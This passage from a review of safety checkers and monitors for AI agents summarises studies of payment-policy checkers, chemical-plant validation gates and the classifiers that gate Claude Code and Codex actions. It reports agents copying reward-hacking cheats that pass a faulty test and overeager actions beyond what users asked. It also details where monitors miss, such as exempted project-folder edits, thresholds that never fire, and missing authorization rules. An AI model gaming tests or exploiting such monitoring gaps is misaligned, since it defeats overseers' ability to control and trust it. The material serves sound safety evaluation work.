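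Almost all of the improvement came from the rule on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another rule was right only 5% of the time. The repeat used the same 50 tasks, so it supports the result for those tasks but doesn't show that the rules would work as well on new ones.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters whether the agent gets an explanation when a call is blocked. The checker enforces a formal policy and blocks any tool call that breaks it. In one condition, the agent learns only that the call did not run. In the other, it also learns which rule it broke and gets a hint about what to do. The tests used five Qwen models on customer service tasks.

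| Condition | Tasks completed | Blocked calls | Blocked actions later completed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 72.7% | none | not applicable |
| Block without a reason | 68.9% | 983 | 5.5% |
| Block with a reason and a hint | 70.9% | 719 | 9.1% |

Agents often repeated a blocked call when they were given no reason for the block. One small model tried each blocked action an average of 1.9 times without a reason and 1.4 times with one. The difference in completed tasks between the two kinds of block could be due to chance. The low recovery rates are only partly a problem, because the policy forbids some of the blocked actions under any circumstances.

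Blocking actions prevents much more harmless work if the agent has no way to get permission. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but gave them no permission to change anything. Attacks through direct instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A payments checker that blocks every unconfirmed transfer would similarly stop legitimate transfers if workers couldn't ask finance for confirmation.

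The checker could also suggest a corrected request. Sankar and colleagues replayed blocked calls and found 252 that failed because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For 88 of them, a program found a similar request that the policy allowed, usually within a few milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have used them.

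### Cheating that spreads after a verdict

Blocking one agent's action may not stop other agents from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to pass that test, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

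Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. In most of the experiments, an automatic rule labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. A cheat that passed the faulty test was therefore labelled "accepted", although no person or AI reviewer had approved it. The rule had missed the cheat (a false negative), and every teammate could read the label.

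Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents that passing the visible tests meant acceptance also increased cheating. Of 68 agents working alone who were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and were not told.

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. Vaid replaced the automatic rule with an AI reviewer that read the code, and the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the record still showed the next worker how to pass the faulty test, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw these cheats in it cheated as well.

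Correcting a wrong verdict helped somewhat. The share of agents who cheated fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The timing of warnings also mattered. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating. Afterwards, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted.

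Cheating could also carry over to other work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so copying isn't inevitable. The problem also occurs outside artificial tests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a run where the platform automatically added every proof that passed its check to a shared library. Agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

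In the payments pipeline, a checker might correctly block a worker's attempt to split a 14,000-dollar payment into two smaller ones. If the blocked request stays in a shared log, another worker could learn from it and try splitting a payment where no checker runs. Hiding rejected attempts from workers while keeping them for auditors might prevent this, but Vaid did not test it.

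## Tests with numerical limits: safety scores and chemical plants

Many checkers compare a number with a limit. The number can be a plain fact, like the payment amount in the AgentSpec rule, or a safety score that a model assigns. In a chemical plant, it can be a pressure or a liquid level. It is easy to tell whether the number has crossed the limit, but harder to decide where to set the limit and whether crossing it means danger.

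### From a score to an alarm

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that checks a model's output while the model is still producing it. After each step *t*, a scoring model gives a safety score *s_t*, where higher means safer. The alarm sounds at the first step whose score falls below a threshold λ:

alarm by step *t* if *s_k* < λ for at least one step *k* from 1 to *t*

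Suppose the payments worker scores 0.9 for reading the invoice, 0.7 for accepting the email as proof of approval and 0.4 for requesting the transfer. With λ = 0.5, the first two steps pass and the alarm sounds at the third. With λ = 0.75, the alarm sounds at the second step, before the worker requests the transfer. A later high score does not cancel the alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could halt the model, call a stronger checker or bring in a person, but their experiments test only the alarms, not these responses.

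### Calibrating the threshold

A higher λ catches more unsafe runs but also raises more false alarms. The developer therefore picks a tolerable false-alarm rate ε and finds the highest λ that keeps false alarms within it. *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies a similar method to agents for machine maintenance, gives a practical reason to set the false-alarm limit first, namely that false alarms lead operators to switch such monitoring off.

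The developer needs *n* past runs that are known to be safe. The method, called conformal risk control, chooses the largest λ for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (share of the *n* safe runs that would raise an alarm) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 safe runs and ε = 0.05, this allows at most four false alarms, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. The developer takes the lowest score from each run and sets λ to the fifth smallest of these 99 numbers. With fewer than 19 safe runs, no threshold satisfies the condition, because even with no false alarms, 1/(*n* + 1) is above 0.05.

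This guarantee holds on average, so an unlucky set of past runs can still produce a bad threshold. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the false-alarm rate below ε with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It needs more data and gives a more cautious threshold.

Both versions assume that the past runs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter. A new kind of invoice or an attacker who adapts to the monitor would break this assumption. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

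A developer can instead calibrate λ on unsafe runs to limit the share of them that the monitor misses. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well the scores separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

In the experiments, both versions kept false alarms within the chosen limits. Detection depended heavily on the scoring model. With a scorer trained for the same kind of harmful text, the monitor caught nearly all unsafe outputs. With Llama Guard, a general safety model, it caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in a set of conversations. On mathematics problems, the monitor caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. When it used the model's own confidence as the score, it caught only about half. It flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more complex method that often caught more of them.

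### Thresholds on agents

These tests used mathematics solutions and conversations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested alarm thresholds on agents that use tools and reported much worse results. Its monitors read a model's internal activity just after the agent received a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and predicted whether the agent would follow them.

One monitor ranked a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to allow 10%. Gao counts an alarm if any of ten attempts at the same task triggers one, which is harsher than counting each attempt separately. Gao also considers 38 cases slightly too few for a firm conclusion.

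False alarms accumulate over repeated checks, just as the risk of a successful attack does over repeated runs. Ten independent checks on a harmless task, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues account for this by calibrating on whole runs, but that leaves fewer data points. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent safe tasks to be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 5%. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 were available, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

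A threshold can also become outdated. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of risk limits for tool calls, reports that with fixed thresholds, risk exceeded the set limit more often as new data became less like the calibration data. It recommends measuring this shift and recalibrating before risk exceeds the limit.

### Five ways to check an action in a chemical plant

Physical limits avoid some of these problems, because a tank overflows at the same level regardless of a model's score. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated plant in which AI agents respond to equipment faults. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone by boiling the liquid and condensing the vapour. Eight automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and levels at their targets.

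The plant has 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. An alarm informs the operator or agent, while an interlock takes control of equipment when a value reaches a limit. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. At 4.00 bar, an interlock stops the heating and opens the vents, and at 4.35 bar, another also cuts the feed and stops the plant. The first interlock can reset only after the pressure falls below 3.80 bar. This gap, called hysteresis, keeps the interlock from switching on and off when the pressure hovers around 4.00 bar.

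In the terms used earlier, alarms are advisory and interlocks are binding. But a binding command can still fail if the equipment is faulty. For example, if a fault limits a vent to 20% of its full opening, a command to open it fully will not open it past 20%.

The agents can change the controllers' targets, reduce production or start spare pumps, but they cannot override an interlock. Every proposal first passes a basic check that the command exists and its values are in range. Vyas and Mercangöz then compared five arrangements:

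1. Executability only: the system carries out the first proposal that passes the basic check.
2. A language-model judge: a second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal.
3. A digital twin: a copy of the simulated plant runs 30 minutes ahead. If no proposal fully restores normal operation, the system uses the best one that improves on doing nothing.
4. Deterministic gates: fixed rules check the agent's written record of the action, including its evidence, the hazard it addresses, the agent's authority and the required procedure.
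5. Gates with projected consequences: the same rules, plus a 30-minute simulation.

The last arrangement measures the fraction of the distance between normal operation and a limit that remains. For an upper limit *L*, normal value *N* and current value *x*, this margin is (*L* − *x*)/(*L* − *N*). Suppose *N* is 3.0 bar and *L* is 4.0 bar. If pressure would peak at 3.4 bar without the action and 3.7 bar with it, the action lowers the smallest margin from 0.6 to 0.3. The gate rejects any action that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2, so it rejects this one even though the pressure would never reach the limit.

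The gates come from *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating proposed industrial actions. An action that fails any gate is ineligible, however good its other results. This matters because an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose an action it has no authority to take. Holding, verifying and escalating to a person count as valid actions. Misra and colleagues stress that people write the rules for each plant and that passing them is not a safety certification. Their two example plants come from the same project, so they don't show how well the framework transfers to other plants.

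Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops with each arrangement and, in brackets, the simulated savings in thousands of dollars compared with no agent. GPT-5 nano appears twice because Vyas and Mercangöz also tested it in a setup that let it act repeatedly during a fault.

| Validation | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
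|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executability only | 9 (179) | 7 (233) | 7 (235) | 7 (235) | 13 (109) |
| Language-model judge | 11 (135) | 6 (245) | 7 (235) | 7 (235) | 15 (70) |
| Digital twin | 5 (260) | 7 (232) | 7 (234) | 7 (234) | 12 (131) |
| Deterministic gates | 5 (259) | 5 (265) | 8 (209) | 7 (235) | 7 (235) |
| Gates with projected consequences | 6 (237) | 7 (237) | 7 (238) | 7 (238) | 9 (197) |

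Each stop count comes from one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. The savings add little information because most of the money comes from a fixed charge of $20,000 per stop.

Validation made little difference in the three middle columns. The agents prevented 11 of the 18 stops without it, and most arrangements failed in the same seven scenarios. Four of these involved a loss of condenser cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits in those four, so a better checker could not have helped the agent find one.

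Validation helped more when GPT-5 nano acted repeatedly. In one scenario, the unvalidated agent lowered the target liquid level in a leaking drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes with no agent. With the digital twin, the system reduced production instead, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

Most of the gates' large benefit for Llama 3.2 3B probably came from the required record, the planning step or the feedback, rather than from blocking bad actions. In four scenarios with a failed pump, the agent did nothing without the gates, but with them it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Blocking actions can't make an idle agent act, so at least one of the other features must have helped.

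The digital twin was also an exact copy of the plant, and the simulated clock stopped while the agent and checker worked. A real plant would offer neither advantage. With Mistral 7B, a decision using the twin took an average of 405 seconds, or 6.75 minutes. The fastest fault stopped the plant 6.9 minutes after it began, so on a real plant a correct verdict could have arrived too late.

### A checker that never fired

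*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested a simulation-based check on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Reasoning models could adjust targets and switch on prepared control procedures. For most types of action, the check ran two six-hour simulations, one with the action and one without. It vetoed an action that would cause a shutdown, make one happen more than six minutes sooner, or push the temperature or pressure too close to its limit.

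The main model, Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, made 468 decisions in 39 episodes, and none triggered the simulation check. A simpler check on the size and range of changes rejected three proposals. Alhazmi then repeated the episodes without the simulation check, and again without any validation. The plant kept running for the full 48 hours in all 39 episodes each time. With only basic control and no model, it did so in 24 episodes.

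This is good evidence that something other than the checks kept the plant running in these episodes. It provides almost no evidence about detection, because there may have been no unsafe actions to flag. The model could run the same simulation before proposing an action, so it may have discarded bad ones itself. Alhazmi removed validation only for this configuration, which had the fewest rejections of the four tested; the others had 10, 13 and 27.

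Across all four configurations, three of 156 episodes ended in a shutdown. In one, the basic controllers would have handled the disturbance alone, but GLM-5.2 took five actions over several hours. Each action passed the check, but together they drained a vessel. The plant shut down about seven hours after the last action, while the check looked only six hours ahead and judged each action separately. Alhazmi writes that all three shutdowns happened without any rejection, but elsewhere reports two vetoes in one of those episodes. Either way, the actions that led to the shutdowns had passed validation.

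The check also allowed many unnecessary actions. The models intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes that needed no intervention, though only one of these interventions caused a shutdown. A stricter gate could block such actions, but in a small pilot with one model, adding such a gate meant that the agent ran the plant without handing over to an operator only 41% of the time, down from 100%.

A monitor can also be silent because of its threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that warn when an agent is about to fail. With thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, 25 of 48 trained versions raised no alert on any test run. Successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the limit. These monitors would look the same in a log as Alhazmi's check. A developer could tell them apart by submitting actions known to be unsafe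 and counting how many each one flags.

### A checker that fired 590 times

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, studied the opposite case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A gate ran a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead. If the forecast crossed any of nine limits, the gate blocked the proposal and substituted the last target it had accepted. It blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals (32%).

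Of these blocks, 534 occurred because one of the nine limits capped the purity of the top product at 99%, which was also its operating target. When the feed to the column changed, the ordinary controller settled slightly above the target, at between 99.004% and 99.063%, so the forecast crossed the limit even when the agent had proposed the right target. A payments checker would similarly block a supplier's regular invoice for 10,000 dollars if the approval limit was 10,000 dollars and the bank added a small fee.

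Rosenthal sorts the 590 blocks by what they changed:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong target with the specified one | 318 |
| Replaced the specified target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier target to use | 51 |

The 221 blocks in the second row had no effect on the column, although a log would record each one as a successful intervention. Of the 51 ended runs, 50 were at one operating point, where the agent had behaved well without the gate. In every run there, the gate rejected the correct target at the first step, before any disturbance began.

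The 318 corrections were useful, and control of the column was as good or better where the gate intervened at the normal operating point. But at least 262 of these corrections came from the misplaced limit, because only 56 blocks had any other cause. After the first step, the gate held the column at the specified target regardless of the agent, so a rule that switched the agent off would have had the same effect.

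Frequent blocking therefore shows that proposals often conflict with the limits, but not that the agent is dangerous or that the checker catches the actions that matter. The gate detected 100% of unsafe proposals, but Rosenthal points out that this was guaranteed, because the same forecast triggered each block and defined which proposals counted as unsafe.

The gate also missed the start of a real problem. Under one disturbance, the agent sometimes treated the column's worsening purity as its new target and followed it down. The early steps passed because the 30-minute forecast for each one stayed within the limits. The gate blocked only the later steps. Blocking them cut the 95th-percentile control error from 11.5 to 0.8 at one operating point, but did not bring the column back to its proper target, because the last accepted target had already drifted. Adding one clarifying instruction to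 the agent's prompt reduced the share of runs with this drift from six in ten to none.

Rosenthal's main recommendation is to set the operating target slightly inside the limit, by more than the controller's usual overshoot. This should remove most of the needless blocks, but Rosenthal has not tested it.

### Evidence from physical plants

The results from *OperAItor*, Alhazmi and Rosenthal all come from simulations, and in each the checker made its forecasts with the same model that simulated the plant. A model of a real plant would be less accurate, and the plant's sensors could give wrong readings.

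In *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), agents controlled a physical test plant at a Korean research institute. The plant produces very dry air, and several research groups use it daily. Before any command reached the plant, a fixed program checked that the agent was allowed to change that setting, that the value was in range, and that no person had recently changed anything. It also limited the size and frequency of changes. The agents brought the controlled value into its target range in 12 of 14 live runs.

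That is evidence that agents can operate real equipment through a checker with numerical limits. But the study mainly examined what the agents needed to know about the plant, and the success rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands the checker would have stopped. None of these studies measured a checker in a commercial plant during normal production.

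## Measurements of checkers in deployed coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, where one mistake can delete data or publish a password. Many used to ask the user to approve each risky step, but several now let a second model, the checker, decide. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their checkers, and outside researchers have tested both.

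### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

The classifier described earlier approves or blocks actions when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in auto mode. Anthropic sorts the actions into three tiers:

1. Reading files, searching code and other actions that change nothing run without a check. So does anything that matches a rule the user has set to "always allow".
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review and undo them with version control, the software that records a project's history.
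3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project folder and the start of a subagent.

An unsafe edit in the second tier therefore counts against coverage, however good the classifier is. Allow rules can reduce coverage further. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that permits every Python command, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive option through, and offers a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier.

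Both stages of the classifier receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent goes further than the user wanted. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

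Newer versions of Claude Code give the classifier some facts that don't come from the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private location.

The classifier can still lose other facts, such as a user's instructions. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block code uploads. But the software doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so the classifier loses it if compaction removes the message. Chen found the same kind of loss in worker agents. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

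Of the two handoff checks, only the first can block anything. The classifier also checks each action a subagent takes, and recent versions review each message one agent sends to another before delivering it.

If the classifier gives no readable verdict, the software blocks the action, which fixes the problem Wang found with unreadable verdicts. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user to decide.

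Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a research preview on March 24. In August it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this. In the latest versions, sessions run from a script start in manual mode and deny any action that would need approval, unless the developer has arranged for it. The default classifier model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, so the error rates from March are for an older checker.

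### Anthropic's error rates

In the March results, the classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of the company.

The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If such actions are also harder for the classifier to detect, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

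Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The added information therefore seems to have improved detection beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

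### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

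Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

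The study is good evidence that the classifier notices obviously dangerous commands more often than people do when those commands appear in a long series of routine requests. The classifier and the testers judged the same commands, and the right answer was known in advance. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a real database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% can't be applied to borderline cases. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers.

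The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it is also possible that the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In real use, people also don't get to check every action. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Users approve 97% of the requests they receive but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when decisions are fewer and more important.

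Two further comparisons in the same article are weaker evidence. In one, Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, perhaps picking manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode overall.

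The other comparison tested attacks hidden in web pages and other material that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models. The models resisted almost all attacks themselves, so the classifier, like Alhazmi's simulation check in the chemical plant, had almost nothing left to catch. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, asked for more independent confirmation of the result.

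In the same test, 19.03% of the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when the model had full access to the computer, and 5.83% succeeded when it ran with OpenAI's own checker and sandbox. This is clearer evidence that the protection around a model can help. The test used July versions of both products, and OpenAI has since updated its checker.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files and run local commands but has no network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer receives tool outputs as well as tool calls, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does.

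After Auto-review denies an action, Codex gets the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, the user was still the default reviewer. Applications that developers build with OpenAI's tools don't get Auto-review automatically.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for Auto-review's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and run without review. Auto-review receives the other 720, approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

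The reviewer therefore judges 7.2% of all actions, but the share of unsafe actions it judges could be much higher or much lower. The sandbox prevents some unsafe actions, such as sending files to an unknown website, unless the agent gets permission, but it allows others, such as deleting the wrong files inside the project. Calculating the share would require counting the unsafe actions among the 9,280 that the reviewer didn't judge. The number of denials doesn't show how well the reviewer detects unsafe actions either, because some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes.

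OpenAI estimated detection on separate test sets, most of them artificial:

| Test | Unsafe cases denied |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Hidden instructions to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The same test with deletion and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| A hard test of monitoring whole runs | 96.1% |

Trębacz and colleagues explain that many of the extra misses in the third row were cases the reviewer considered too minor to block, and that the researchers often agreed. The last figure counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. That is easier than catching a particular action, because a long run gives the reviewer many chances.

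Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Users approve almost everything, so it may have been right not to approve some of the other 0.9%.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions "may act within the sandbox in ways Auto-review never sees". They recommend other forms of monitoring for that risk, such as reading the model's reasoning. The theorem on complete coverage also implies that Auto-review can't guarantee compliance with any rule that an agent could break without leaving the sandbox.

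### An independent test of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what the companies' figures leave out. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files, cancelling computing jobs and restarting services. For example, a user might write "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also contains a colleague's job for the same ticket. An answer key listed the targets that the agent was allowed to change in each task.

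The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each one with the answer key, and its labels matched a person's in 44 of 50 cases.

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% |
| Skipped it (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% |
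| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% |

The classifier never received 93 of the actions (36.8%), because they were edits to files in the project folder. Ji and colleagues don't calculate coverage and detection for unsafe actions, but both follow from the table. There were 142 unsafe actions, of which 91 reached the classifier and 27 were blocked:

*c* = 91/142 = 64.1%

*d* = 27/91 = 29.7%

*c* × *d* = 27/142 = 19.0%

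Enforcement is 1 here because the software carries out every block. If the classifier had received every unsafe action and classified the extra ones as accurately as the others, it would have stopped 30% of all unsafe actions. If it had received only the actions it did but classified them all correctly, it would have stopped 64%. Poor detection was the bigger problem in this test, but fixing it alone would have let through more than a third of the unsafe actions.

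The gap in coverage came almost entirely from one kind of task. In those tasks, the agent often couldn't find the usual tool for deleting stored files, so it edited the list of files directly. These edits were 49 of the 51 unsafe actions that skipped the classifier. In the other three kinds of task, coverage was 97% (56 of 58) and detection was 38% (21 of 56).

The agent wasn't trying to avoid the classifier; it used an available tool that Anthropic happened to have exempted. In an ordinary software project, changing a file in the project folder doesn't cancel anyone's job, so coverage is probably better than 64%. But some companies control live systems through files in a project folder, and current versions still exempt edits, except to certain protected files.

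The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it judged and 31.9% of the safe ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. It seems to have responded to how serious an action looked. It blocked a larger share of unsafe actions on high-impact targets, such as live services, than on low-impact ones, but the share of safe actions it blocked also rose, from 9% to 35%.

Auto mode made little difference to how often the agent completed tasks safely. It did so on 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Each request ran only once, so this gap could be due to chance.

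### How 17% and 81% can both be right

Anthropic's 17% miss rate measures the classifier's judgement, while Ji and colleagues' 81% also includes actions that the classifier never received. This difference explains only about 11 of the 64 points between the two figures, because Ji and colleagues still found a miss rate of 70% among the actions that the classifier judged.

Most of the difference must come from the actions themselves. A checker that is good at recognising dangerous kinds of action can still be poor at recognising the wrong target. Anthropic's 52 cases were real actions that someone had considered dangerous, such as overwriting a project's history. In Ji and colleagues' test, permitted and forbidden targets look nearly the same. For example, cancelling a colleague's job uses the same command as cancelling one's own, with a different job number.

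Neither figure is the miss rate an ordinary user should expect, because Anthropic's sample leaves out dangers that nobody noticed, and Ji and colleagues' test contains far more ambiguity than normal work.

### Rules the checker never received

A follow-up study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of the misses weren't errors of judgement. The researchers repeated the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions they received, respectively. Again, none blocked these actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

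The researchers then examined what a checker would have needed to know, and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, some requests asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker this.

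Yang and colleagues replayed the recorded actions with one sentence added to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch.

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
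| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The actions and the checkers stayed the same, so the added sentence caused the improvement. Claude Code's rate for the original requests differs from the 54% above because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer. In three rounds, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not fix the misses. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage, and the software blocks any action that has no verdict. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

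Tool outputs helped checkers once they were given the rule. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so the checker needs an earlier search result to find out who owns the job. In tests of nine models under the same procedure, checkers with the rule but no tool outputs missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, while those with both missed 4%. Withholding tool outputs from Claude Code's classifier therefore makes it less accurate when the right decision depends on what a number refers to.

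In one replay with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of those, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A company that wants to make permission a strict requirement would have to prevent the reviewer from weighing it against risk.

Putting the rules in the request helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents repeated the tasks this way, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

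These rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users' own instructions will be less complete and less accurate. In the payments pipeline, a checker that hasn't been given the 10,000-dollar rule can't enforce it.

### Running a command before approving it

Some dangers don't appear in the request or the command. *make clean*, a common command for deleting temporary files, runs whatever instructions the project has stored under that name. In one project it may delete temporary files, and in another the source code. *Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a system that runs each shell command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

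1. The software saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
2. The command runs there while the software records what it does. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. The software reduces the record to a short report on changed files, attempted network connections, output and any reading of passwords or other secrets.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
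5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it doesn't, the software restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

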